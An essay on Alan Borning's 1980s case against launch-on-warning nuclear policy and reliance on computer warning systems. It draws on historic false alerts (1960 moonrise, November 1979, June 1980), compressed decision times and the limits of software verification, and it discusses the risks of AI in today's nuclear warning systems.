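# Alan Borning's case against launch on warning and automated nuclear decisions

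## Launch on warning and how Borning came to oppose it

In the 1980s the American computer scientist Alan Borning asked whether launch on warning was a responsible policy. Under this policy, a country launches its retaliatory nuclear missiles when its sensors and computers report enemy missiles on the way, before any warhead has exploded. The United States and the Soviet Union had each built the early-warning system that the policy requires. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine within seconds of launch, radars pick up missiles in flight, and computers turn the readings into a message for a command post. The American post belonged to NORAD, the US-Canadian command that runs the missile warning centre in Colorado. Its system had several times reported Soviet missiles that did not exist, most famously in June 1980, when a computer chip failed. Borning concluded that the reliability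 of such systems was too doubtful to justify risking nuclear war by depending on them.

### Borning and his texts

Borning taught at the University of Washington in Seattle from 1980 to 2016. In *Alan Borning*, a short biography on his university web page, he describes his research in the first half of that time as work on programming languages. He was also a founding member of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and sat on its board for four years. Some of the research for his nuclear papers came from "Computer Reliability and Nuclear War", a graduate seminar at the university in autumn 1982.

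Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, trace Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility to a 1981 mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Its members copied Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose doctors used their professional standing to oppose nuclear war. The members argued over whether to call military computing wrong or merely unworkable. Borning mostly makes the technical case in his papers, but ends them by calling nuclear war a political problem that needs a political solution.

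Borning made the argument three times, with different wording each time. He wrote the first version for a congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which printed it in October 1984. The magazine Computers and People (1985) reprinted it a few months later. In this version, the bluntest of the three, he called launch on warning "simply not an acceptable policy" and said it seemed "foolhardy". The longest version, *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987), appeared in February 1987 in *Communications of the ACM*, the journal of the main American computing society. Borning dropped both phrases but again asked whether either superpower could responsibly adopt policies that assume computers will work without failure, and again argued that neither could.

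Borning shortened the article for the book *Breakthrough* (1988) and kept its title, *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*. The question changed only in this version, where it became one about policies that could result in accidental nuclear war if a computer failed. More policies are unacceptable under this wording than under the earlier one, since a government can plan for computer failure and still end up in a war because of one. A search found no later statements by Borning on nuclear weapons or AI.

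### How long a country waits

Borning placed launch on warning on a spectrum of retaliation policies that differ in how long a country waits to launch once it believes an attack is imminent or under way.

| Policy | When retaliation can begin | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Before any enemy warhead explodes | Sensor reports of missiles on the way |
| Launch under attack, where it has a separate meaning | After stronger confirmation | A second sensor, or in some versions an explosion |
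| Launch on impact | After at least one explosion | A report of the explosion |
| Riding out the attack | After the strike | Certainty that an attack took place |
| No immediate second use | 24 hours after the attack | The same, with time to take stock |

The last row describes a proposal by Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a well-informed critic of launch on warning. Borning thought the proposal would make a crisis much more stable if the command system could survive for a day.

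The term "launch under attack" has caused much confusion. The National Security Archive (2019), a Washington group that obtains and publishes declassified records, notes that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it as a launch after warning and before the first impact, which makes it a synonym of launch on warning. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, used it to mean that commanders would wait for confirmation of an attack before launching. The Canadian physician Alan Phillips suspected that the ambiguity was sometimes useful. He wrote in *No Launch on Warning* that military spokesmen have denied a policy of launch on warning and claimed one of launch under attack, as if they would wait for an explosion.

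The 1984 text calls launch on warning "one extreme" of the spectrum, and the 1987 text treats it as one point on the spectrum. Both describe the pressure to move towards it as a symptom. Military doctrine holds that missiles and command posts at fixed, known locations are indispensable. Planners see their vulnerability as an urgent problem, new weapons make them more vulnerable, and the time for a decision shrinks. On Borning's account, a better warning computer would not remove the cause.

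### Why planners wanted the option

The new weapons were accurate missiles. Engineers measure accuracy by the radius of the circle in which half the warheads should land. Borning gave reported figures of 1,300 metres for the old American Titan II and 280 metres for a version of the Minuteman III, and a similar improvement for Soviet missiles. The Pershing II, which compared live radar images of the ground with a stored map as it came down, could reportedly hit within 30 metres. A fixed concrete silo can survive a near miss of a kilometre or so, but is much less likely to survive one of a few hundred metres.

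In 1970 Paul Nitze, a veteran of American nuclear policy and a negotiator in the arms talks with Moscow, saw three ways to deal with the threat to the Minuteman silos. The United States could build its own first-strike capability, adopt launch on warning, or replace its land-based missiles with missiles at sea. Nitze called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but thought Washington might be forced into it. It was attractive because it required no new missiles, since the existing ones could be launched before an attack destroyed them in their silos.

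The deterrence argument for launch on warning is better than its critics sometimes allow. A Soviet first strike on the silos gains nothing unless the missiles are still inside. If they might be gone, the strike could waste warheads on empty silos and bring on the retaliation it was supposed to prevent. The Soviet planner does not have to be certain that Washington would launch, because a fair chance is enough to deter the strike. If the strike is deterred, nobody has to launch on warning.

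Harold Brown, later President Carter's secretary of defence, argued in 1970 that the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make an attack on the Minuteman fields "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition, though he stopped short of recommending it as a doctrine. In testimony that Borning quotes, General Ellis of the Strategic Air Command told the Senate in 1981 that the option was useful because the enemy could never be sure the United States would not use it. President Reagan's directive NSDD 13, from the same year, made it policy not to "rely on" launch on warning in an irrevocable manner, and to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about the American response. Only the bombers, which a commander can recall, had to be ready to take off on warning.

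Some people who accepted this reasoning stopped short of endorsing launch on warning as a policy. In a 1975 study, the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, favored having the technical capability because it would help deter an attack, but advised against declaring the policy. RAND judged that the survival of land-based missiles mattered too little to justify such an awesome commitment. Launch on warning also protected only part of the American deterrent, since an attacker who destroyed every silo would still face the missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union had more to lose because it kept a larger share of its weapons on land.

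The argument does not account for false alerts. Doubt in Moscow about American intentions does not prevent a faulty message in Colorado, and a force that can launch quickly enough to make the threat believable can also launch in response to that message. Some planners hoped to reduce this risk by adopting the policy only in a crisis. Borning regarded that as an admission that they did not fully trust the warning systems, even though they would start relying on them when caution was most needed.

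### What officials said and what the forces did

For two decades American officials mostly said they would not launch on warning. Robert McNamara, secretary of defence under Kennedy, reportedly told an Air Force general that it would never happen while he held the job, even if avoiding it took 10,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1969 the Nixon White House wanted to tell newspaper columnists that the idea was "dangerous and irresponsible". According to its briefing paper, half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false, although the new warning satellite might produce only one false alarm a year.

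Missile crews, meanwhile, were practising launch on warning. Blair told the National Security Archive that he rehearsed it "a hundred times" as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974. In 1978 a Pentagon study for the Carter administration found that a working capability existed and that it might strengthen deterrence, but rejected relying on it to keep the missile force effective. According to the study, a president could decide on retaliation in a few minutes but, as a matter of policy, should not have to. Brown still backed the option as an interim measure, and on 1 October 1979 a launch-under-attack option for the Minuteman force entered the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American plan for nuclear war.

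William Odom, a lieutenant colonel on the White House national security staff, tried to have it taken back out that autumn. He wrote in a memorandum that the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that the missile fields were under attack. He also thought the target list made little sense, since many of the missiles would hit Soviet silos that were already empty. He added that if the president ordered a larger strike a few minutes later, explosions from the first could destroy the arriving American warheads. The National Security Archive thinks it unlikely that the memorandum went further than his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski.

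Odom's second and third objections would hold even with perfect sensors, so they are a useful supplement to Borning's. The first was tested within weeks, when a NORAD computer reported a massive Soviet attack on 9 November 1979. The outcome gives some support to both sides, because the system raised a false alarm but its satellites and other sensors helped to show that the attack was not real.

Odom's memorandum and the 1978 Pentagon study were still secret when Congress took up the question in 1983. The Reagan administration had proposed putting its new MX missile in existing Minuteman silos, where Soviet warheads could reach it. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, repeatedly told senators that the missiles would be vulnerable "only if we ride out the attack". Vessey added that the Soviets could not be sure the United States would do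 so. When senators asked whether the United States was therefore moving towards launch under attack, both men refused to say. Their refusal was consistent with NSDD 13, which depended on keeping the answer unclear, but it also withheld the answer from the legislators funding the missile.

Blair was more direct when he testified to a House committee in 1985. He said that declared doctrine was a poor guide to how the forces would be used, and that the forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning" because commanders had little confidence that they could absorb an attack and still retaliate. He called the warning system fairly fault tolerant, but not enough for such reliance. Borning quoted him at length and concluded that both superpowers regarded launch on warning as an option, whatever they declared. Documents released since then support his conclusion about the United States. They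 also show that the policy he urged his readers not to adopt had already been in the war plan for five years when his first paper appeared.

### The three powers today

George W. Bush criticised the launch-on-warning posture as a candidate and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but as of 2019 the National Security Archive found that neither had changed it. In 2026 the Pentagon opened a review of nuclear strategy to give the White House more options, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the official in charge, reportedly also wants less emphasis on "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy as many of an enemy's nuclear weapons as possible. The reported changes do not include an end to launch on warning.

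*Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), from the Arms Control Association, argues that damage limitation pushes Russia and China to launch sooner in a crisis, before American warheads can reach their forces. The association campaigns for disarmament, but its reasoning here is the same as that of the American planners who worried about their own silos. A defence of land-based missiles from NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University, argues that because the silos are scattered over five states, an enemy would have to use many warheads on them and could not disguise the attack. That advantage holds even if a country rides out the attack instead of launching before impact.

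Russia's position and the Soviet history behind it are harder to establish. The Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, denied in March 1983 that his country was adopting launch on warning. Blair held that the policy later became central to Soviet and then Russian planning. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disagreed about the Soviet period in the title of a 2019 article, "Does Russia Have a Launch-on-Warning Posture? The Soviet Union Didn't".

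The launch speed of Soviet missiles fits both views. American intelligence concluded in the late 1970s that up to 70 per cent of Soviet land-based missiles could be ready to launch in about three minutes, and took this as a sign that launch on warning had become feasible. But Podvig gives nearly the same time for missiles that had already withstood a nuclear strike, with a 90-second pause followed by a 60-second launch cycle. A fast launch would be useful whether or not a country waited for the first explosions.

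The case is stronger for present-day Russia. The National Security Archive judges that Vladimir Putin's remarks at the Valdai forum in October 2018 strongly suggest a policy of striking back on warning. Russia's published doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against the country among the conditions for nuclear use, which permits Russia to launch before impact but does not require it to.

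For decades, China had a small force that could retaliate only after a strike had landed. The US Defense Department's annual reports on the Chinese military have described a move towards launch on warning since the early 2020s, along with new missile silos and warning satellites. This is a rival's assessment, and China has not announced such a policy.

Formal limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals have meanwhile lapsed. Gebara (2026) told the US Congress that New START, the last nuclear arms control treaty between Washington and Moscow, expired in February. The Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations* reports that in May 2026 the United States reaffirmed its commitment to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. That commitment would still allow a president to order a launch based on a warning, minutes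 before the predicted impact.

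## How short decision times hand the decision to computers

Borning argues that as missiles become more accurate and governments station some of them closer to the enemy, a country that fears for its silos and command posts has less time between the first warning and the first explosion. People cannot properly weigh a nuclear launch in a few minutes. If the country still insists on launching within those minutes, the output of its warning computers decides the matter, because nobody has time to check it.

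Borning worded this conclusion more strongly in 1985 than in 1987. In Computers and People he called launch on warning a strategy "where we turn the decisions over to computers". He found this foolhardy, since computers are no better at such decisions than the programmers who write their software. In the 1987 article he wrote only that the policy would force both countries to put "still greater reliance" on their warning and command systems.

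Borning argued that minutes are too few for the decision, citing psychologists who had repeatedly found that judgment deteriorates under time pressure. The 1987 article also cites the growth of "data fusion", software that merges reports from many sensors into one picture. As the data increase and the deadlines shorten, people have less time to check the computer's output, and a program usually gives no sign that it has exceeded its limits.

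### Counting the minutes

A Soviet land-based missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and by Borning's figures the radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could detect it within 15. RAND estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision, according to the National Security Archive. Launch on warning therefore leaves roughly eight minutes for officers to assess the attack and reach the president, and for the president to decide.

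The count is only an illustration. The eight minutes are the time left after both satellites and radars have reported a launch, but satellites report it well before radars do, so officers can start work earlier. The time needed to launch is also disputed. Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas allowed 15 minutes for crews to decode and carry out the order, which would leave the president no time after radar confirmation. Blair told the National Security Archive that the analysts were mistaken and that crews in the early 1970s needed three minutes at most.

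Robert McNamara reportedly swore never to launch on warning, but in 1961 he wrote to a senator that 15 minutes would be enough for officials to assess a warning, confer with the president and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. That schedule could work only if nobody stopped to question the warning.

The Soviet Union had less time. American Pershing II missiles in Western Europe would arrive 12 minutes or less after launch, though experts disputed whether they could reach the command centres around Moscow. If Soviet missiles had needed RAND's figure of seven minutes to launch, at most five minutes would have remained for detection, assessment and decision. With the three-minute launch that American intelligence attributed to many of them, at most nine would have remained. Missiles on American submarines in the Arctic had been able to strike the Soviet Union since the 1960s,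 but Borning wrote that the combination of short flight times and great accuracy was new.

A 1981 study by the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave an even shorter time. Burr (2012) traced the study through a top-secret official history in *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack*. In one of its scenarios, Soviet submarines attacked while American forces were already on full alert, and the first attacks on the American command and communications network came 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send out the order in that time.

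The 3.5 minutes are not comparable with the eight because they run until the command network comes under attack, not until warheads reach the silos. Burr also cautions that the Americans may have exaggerated the Soviet ability to paralyse the network. The study supports Borning on the shortage of time, but it predicted a failure to launch, whereas he feared a launch by mistake. The Joint Chiefs asked for better communications so that the country could respond quickly to a warning, which in Borning's terms meant dealing with a shortage of time by demanding more of the machines.

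### Whether the president still decides

Taken literally, the 1985 wording is wrong about the United States, where no computer can launch a missile by itself and the president must give the order. Defenders of the current posture stress this. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert* argues that the missiles can leave within minutes of a presidential order, but the president has several options and need not launch at the first warning.

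The president's freedom to refuse matters because the submarines would survive and could retaliate later. But a president with eight minutes cannot gather independent evidence, and instead hears a summary of the sensor and computer reports from officers who may already believe them. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2024), in *The Author Responds*, puts the decision time at less than ten minutes. He expects Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, to press for a launch if convinced the attack is real. On this account, the president makes the decision almost entirely on the basis of the warning system, which is closer to Borning's 1987 wording than to his 1985 wording.

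The president might also be out of reach. In 1978 the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, concluded that a president caught in Washington could command the forces until the warheads arrived or try to escape, but not both. The Pentagon's 1978 study of launch under attack found that the policy would require a way to pass authority quickly to a well-briefed successor if communications with the president failed.

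Clifford Johnson, whom Borning thanked for help with the 1987 article, sued the secretary of defence in San Francisco over this problem. He argued that a launch-on-warning capability usurped Congress's power to declare war and, because the president would not have time to decide, unlawfully delegated the president's powers to subordinates. The case was pending when Borning wrote, and a search did not find the court's ruling. The suit did not end launch on warning. According to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers*, it remains in place for the Minuteman III and will carry over to its successor, the Sentinel, due from around 2030.

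### Why better engineering is not enough

Some of NORAD's problems came from poor engineering. Its main computers used a 1960s design, and as late as 1980 it was sending critical messages without standard error checks. Borning agreed that better practice would help, but he was more concerned about the failures that would remain even with good engineering.

Borning's best example dates from 5 October 1960, when NORAD's warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. A radar at Thule in Greenland had detected the rising moon. Borning classed this as an error in the specification, which states what a system should do in each situation, because nobody had thought about the moon when writing it. The 99.9 per cent figure could reflect only the possibilities the designers had considered, so it could not rule out a false alarm from a cause they had missed.

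Some computer scientists hoped to remove errors with proofs of correctness, in which a person or a computer shows mathematically that a program meets its specification. Others worked on automatic programming, in which a computer writes the program from the specification. Both methods can eliminate mistakes made in turning the specification into code. Neither would have prevented the moonrise alarm, because a program can meet its specification even if the specification leaves out the moon. Borning suggested that "proof of relative consistency" would be a better name than "proof of correctness".

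Engineers can prove that a specification does not contradict itself, or that it provides an action for every input on a given list, but they cannot prove that the list includes everything that might happen. When Borning wrote, researchers had proved simple compilers correct but were far from being able to do the same for the programs that analysed satellite data. Verification has advanced a great deal since then, but his objection would apply even to a perfect proof.

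People usually discover what a specification has left out by using the system. Routine operation soon reveals a problem such as radar echoes from the moon. But a nuclear warning system also has to work during a severe crisis, with both sides on high alert, and nobody can responsibly stage many such crises as tests. When Borning wrote, the United States had never convened a Missile Attack Conference, the highest level of consultation in its warning procedure, which brings in the president. Simulated attacks help, but their designers test for the circumstances they expect.

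Backup equipment brings its own problems. The first space shuttle had four main computers running the same software and a fifth running a different system. A correction to an earlier timing fault created a 1-in-67 chance that the computers would not synchronise when the crew switched them on, which delayed the launch. This new fault arose from the backup arrangement that was meant to make the shuttle safe. Borning also cited an estimate that 20 to 50 per cent of software fixes introduce a new error.

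Defenders of launch on warning can reply that a false alert would have to appear on two kinds of sensor. The McDonnell Douglas analysts called the chance of matching false alarms from two such systems at the same time "infinitesimal". Borning also thought it very small in normal circumstances. The disagreement is about whether the two systems fail independently. If they do, and each gives a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000, both will do so in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. That calculation doesn't hold if the false alarms can share a cause. Borning gave the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a fire in one cable tray disabled a large number of backup safety systems in 1975.

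Borning did not estimate the probability of accidental war. He said that he would not try to prove that military systems will fail, only that there is considerable doubt about whether they can be reliable enough. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to rely on the systems. Even supporters of launch on warning concede that nobody can make it absolutely reliable, according to *‘Launch On Warning’*, a Science for the People article critical of the policy. The article also cites Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, who warned in 1969 that launching in response to a small or accidental Soviet attack could turn it into a full-scale war. Perfect sensors would not solve this problem, because the warning would be true.

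### Relying on the system only in a crisis

In 1985 Borning's only objection to activating the policy just during crises was that doing so admits distrust of the warning system. He added the point about bad timing in 1987.

Distrust of a system is a good reason to limit its use, so the charge of inconsistency is the weaker part of this objection. If dangerous false alerts occurred at random once a year and the policy was active for two weeks, the chance of one occurring in that time would be about 1 in 26. An alert during a crisis is also more likely to be genuine than one at a calm time.

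The point about timing is stronger. The calculation assumes that false alerts are no more frequent in a crisis than in peacetime, but anyone's only experience is from peacetime. In a crisis, forces are moving, crews are under strain and people are using procedures for the first time. The officers on duty are also less willing to dismiss a warning as a computer error. Switching the policy on only in a crisis reduces the time at risk, but the system has not really been tested in those conditions.

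### Garwin's fifty missiles

Richard Garwin, a physicist and veteran defence consultant, made the most careful proposal that Borning discussed. In an article from the winter of 1979–80, he recommended building a reliable system for launch under attack, but enabling it only if the American submarines became vulnerable. If the system detected a massive attack, it would launch about 50 Minuteman III missiles and keep the rest. The launched missiles could leave their silos unarmed, and an encrypted command would arm them in flight. Garwin also considered launching them armed, with or without a command to disarm them.

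The response would be fixed in advance. National leaders would decide only whether a massive attack was under way, using evidence from several infrared satellites and without waiting for radar. Of the American retaliation plans Borning described, this one comes closest to turning decisions over to computers, as he put it, although a person would still have to confirm the attack.

Garwin calculated the risk that a stray signal would match the launch code. A random signal has one chance in 10²⁰ of matching a 20-digit code. Even if 1,000 signals arrived every minute, or about 530 million a year, the chance of an accidental firing would be roughly 1 in 190 billion a year. Garwin concluded that this would shorten the average human life by less than 0.1 seconds. If a firing killed everyone, a newborn expected to live 70 years would lose about 0.4 seconds on average, so his figure holds only if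 at least three quarters of humanity survive. The difference hardly matters, because he expected fewer than one stray signal a year and planned to require two codes.

Borning accepted the calculation "in a narrow sense" but called it very misleading, because it leaves out everything else that might go wrong. A code protects against noise and intruders, but not against the proper authorities sending the correct code because they believe a false warning. Von Hippel made the same distinction in 2024, when a critic responded to his article on mistaken launches by describing the safeguards against unauthorised launches.

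Borning also objected that Garwin would have abandoned dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor must report an attack. Using several satellites protects against the failure of one, but they all look for the same infrared signal, so something that resembles a rocket flame could mislead them all. He added that a mistaken launch could be dangerous even if the missiles were unarmed. Soviet officers would see 50 missiles approaching, could not know that the warheads were unarmed, and might retaliate.

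Garwin wanted to launch only a few missiles, and to launch them unarmed, because the sensors might give a false warning. But these precautions limit the damage only if the Soviet Union waits to see what the missiles do, and his own proposal called for the United States to launch without waiting to see what Soviet missiles did.

No direct reply by Garwin to Borning turned up, but he defended launch under attack in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin, 1987*. Asked whether relying on it was dangerous, he said that nobody should plan to rely on it. He valued it as a "last ditch capability" in case the submarines unexpectedly became vulnerable. He hoped the Soviet Union had the same capability, because Soviet leaders without it might feel they had to strike first.

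In the same interview, Garwin said the worst case would be for both sides to have accurate missiles and no other retaliatory force, each waiting on a "hair trigger" for the other to strike. He thought that neither country should have made its missiles more accurate. Garwin and Borning therefore largely agreed about the cause of the danger. Garwin wanted insurance in case the safer forces failed, but Borning doubted that anyone could build it without creating a new danger.

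### Ninety seconds to act

The stronger wording of 1985 is almost literally true of missile defence. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in March 1983, was supposed to destroy Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning. The system would have had to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch. Borning saw virtually no possibility that national leaders could take part in the decision to act.

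A Pentagon study team expected the software to need 6 to 10 million lines of code. Programs of that size are no longer unusual, so length is a weaker objection now. Testing would have been a problem at any length, because only a nuclear war would have tested the whole system. A second Pentagon panel recommended a looser design, with battle stations that could operate separately. Borning replied that each station would then have to do the work of the whole system, and that the stations would still affect one another. For instance, debris from one station's target could confuse the next station's sensors.

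A defence activated by mistake would in itself do less harm than a missile launched by mistake. However, some of the proposed weapons were nuclear devices, and others would be launched on missiles from submarines, which could be hard to distinguish quickly from an attack. Borning thought the main danger was that the system would be integrated with the rest of the strategic forces, so an accidental activation could trigger other responses. General James Abrahamson, who directed the programme, suggested putting important parts under automatic control only during a crisis, but Borning objected that this was the worst time for an accident.

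The Strategic Computing Initiative applied artificial intelligence to military work more broadly. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed it in 1983 as a five-year programme costing $600 million. DARPA planned a robot vehicle for reconnaissance and attack, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system that would propose courses of action and send out orders. The AI of the time often worked from rules written by experts. Borning expected such a system to give useful answers only in situations the experts had foreseen, the same limitation that led to the moonrise false alarm.

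### Vulnerable forces and risky uses of AI

Current AI systems learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, but in nuclear warning they have a similar weakness. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) points out that there is no large record of nuclear attacks to learn from. Developers would therefore have to train a warning system on simulated attacks, and a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include. Horowitz also warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine over better evidence of their own. This would make a president's or duty officer's eight minutes an even weaker check on the computer.

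Borning acknowledges that militaries and political leaders have reasons to keep AI away from launch decisions, since armed forces want their weapons to work and leaders dislike having their options limited. He also accepts that recognizing a real launch faster could give a president more time to think. By the count above, software that shortened assessment by two minutes would give the president ten minutes instead of eight. The extra time helps only if people use it to question the warning and the software does not add false alerts.

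Horowitz expects a country's choice to depend mainly on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a first strike. The less confident it is, the more likely it is to accept a fast but unreliable use of AI. He suggests North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted than the United States. He also thinks faster conventional warfare could push governments towards launch on warning, or towards giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. He presents these as theoretical predictions because there is little evidence yet of how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems.

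Borning similarly traced the pressure for launch on warning to fears for fixed silos and command posts. But the American record he discussed fits poorly with Horowitz's prediction, because the United States prepared to launch on warning even though it had submarines that no Soviet strike could destroy. The 1981 study suggests an explanation, since it found the weakness in the network that carried the orders. A country's leaders may still want to launch early if they doubt that an order to retaliate would reach their safe submarines after an attack.

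## How people caught the false alerts, and what they need to do so

A false warning does little harm if somebody recognises it before a launch order goes out. American officers caught several in 1979 and 1980, and Borning based his view of human judgment largely on how they did so.

### The alert of 3 June 1980

At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command's post near Omaha, Nebraska, showed two missiles approaching from Soviet submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and a display at the Pentagon's command centre showed submarine-launched missiles. About 100 B-52 crews started their engines, missile crews went to a higher state of alert, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. The senior duty officers at the three posts held a conference.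 According to Borning, the alert ended three minutes and 12 seconds after it began.

The reported attack existed only in the messages between the command posts. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to test its lines. These had the same form as a real warning, but with a zero in the "missiles detected" field, and they had no error check. When a chip failed in the computer that assembled the messages, other digits replaced some of the zeros.

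Borning called these digits random, but his main source, a Senate inquiry, found that the chip put the number 2 in place of some zeros, and that only the recipient and the position varied at random (Hart and Goldwater, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, 1980). That fits most of the missile counts (2, then 200, then 2,020) in *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980), a memorandum from Harold Brown to President Carter, but not the 9,000 missiles that one command post saw for a few seconds during a similar fault on 28 May. NORAD could not make the 46-cent chip fail again in tests, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

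The officers had three reasons to doubt that the attack was real. NORAD and its sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. The last two reasons depended on the fault being crude. If the chip had sent the same believable number to every post, the officers' only reason for doubt would have been that the sensors had detected nothing. Brown wrote that the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so the duty officers knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false.

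Ending the alert took much longer than the three minutes and 12 seconds Borning reported. According to Brown's memorandum, the conference closed 32 minutes after the first false display. The times in *3/6 June False Indications*, a military talking paper (Budura, 1980), agree with this, and no conference of any kind began until 14 minutes into the incident. Borning's figure is not in the Senate report. It may come from the press, since his references include a newspaper article headlined "False missile alert required 3 minutes to cancel".

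Thirty-two minutes is slightly longer than the flight of a Soviet land-based missile, but the officers recognised the fault within minutes, and they would presumably have hurried if they had believed the warning. Their procedures continued after they had decided it was false. Hart and Goldwater report that the Pentagon's duty officer called the higher-level conference partly to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. Calling the conference triggered the launch of the command aircraft in Hawaii, which by the senators' account took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was wrong.

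### The simulated attack of November 1979

Seven months earlier, on 9 November 1979, the officers had faced a much more convincing false attack. Borning wrote that someone had loaded a test tape of simulated attack data into a NORAD computer that was mistakenly connected to the live warning system. The National Security Archive calls this story a distortion. Software for a test of NORAD's computers got into the regular warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

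This time NORAD's own screen showed the attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines, and its staff did not immediately see that it was false. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed Brown's report of what happened next to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong, because they also received data directly from the sensors. The warning satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no missiles.

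Brown wrote that the officers rejected the warning in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. This alert is better evidence for the value of a second source than the one in June 1980, because the simulation was realistic and the officers saw no implausible numbers to make them suspicious.

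A separate source is less useful when the sensor itself is wrong and the flight time is short. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned Odom at four in the morning. He told Brzezinski that the call was "chilling" and made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five ...", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

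Officers had plenty of practice with doubtful warnings. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences in 18 months to assess a possible threat to North America, or nearly two a week, in addition to thousands of routine ones. Only four went to the next level. This practice presumably helped officers recognise false alerts, but it could also make them careless. After the November alert, Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained of a disturbing "complacency" about false alerts. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

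### Borning's verdict

Borning agreed with most reviewers that the United States was "nowhere near" launching its missiles during these alerts. The procedures required confirmation from a second kind of sensor and gave people enough time to notice that a computer was malfunctioning. Hart and Goldwater reached the same conclusion, as did Brown, who told Carter that "human safeguards" had worked well even though the failures had weakened his confidence in the computers.

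In one account, a false alert was caught with less time to spare. Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, recounted that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when a third call told him that the other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but the Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* places it in June 1980. In either case, the White House was told of an attack well before it was told of any doubts, although officers in the command posts had noticed almost at once that the warning systems disagreed.

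The political scientist Scott Sagan raised a broader objection. He argued that the outcome could have been worse if one of the alerts had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a crisis in relations with Moscow. A coincidence with a test was realistic, since the Soviet Union was test-launching 50 to 60 missiles a year in the early 1980s. In March 1980, one of four missiles fired from submarines in a training exercise had itself led to a high-level conference. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that low tensions with Moscow in November 1979 made officers sceptical of the warning from the start.

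Sagan's objection limits Borning's verdict but doesn't overturn it. Borning applied his verdict only to periods of relative calm, when he thought the system could probably handle one error or even a few.

### What officers could check

Borning doubted that people were reliable safeguards. He listed operator error among the main causes of system failure and cited worrying figures on alcohol and drug abuse among military staff with access to nuclear weapons. He also retold a story about the general in charge of NORAD's combat operations, who picked up the special telephone to the Pentagon to demonstrate it to a visitor and got no response. The general explained that he had not known he had to dial 0 for the operator.

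The bomber alerts of June 1980 show that a duty officer can add little protection if the rules leave him nothing to judge. The Strategic Air Command had instructed its duty officer to alert the crews on any indication of an attack. When the fault came back on 6 June, the crews started their engines again, even though NORAD was deliberately running the same equipment to reproduce the error. Afterwards the command changed the rule so that, in most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with data received directly from the sensors. Budura describes a similar rule, under which the bombers would wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or sensor data arrived directly.

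Until June 1980, NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts. It then added a display of its outgoing messages and gave the filler messages a different format from real warnings. The GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, judged in 1981 that these changes and better error checking should keep the same failure from happening again. Hart and Goldwater still expected false alerts from other causes.

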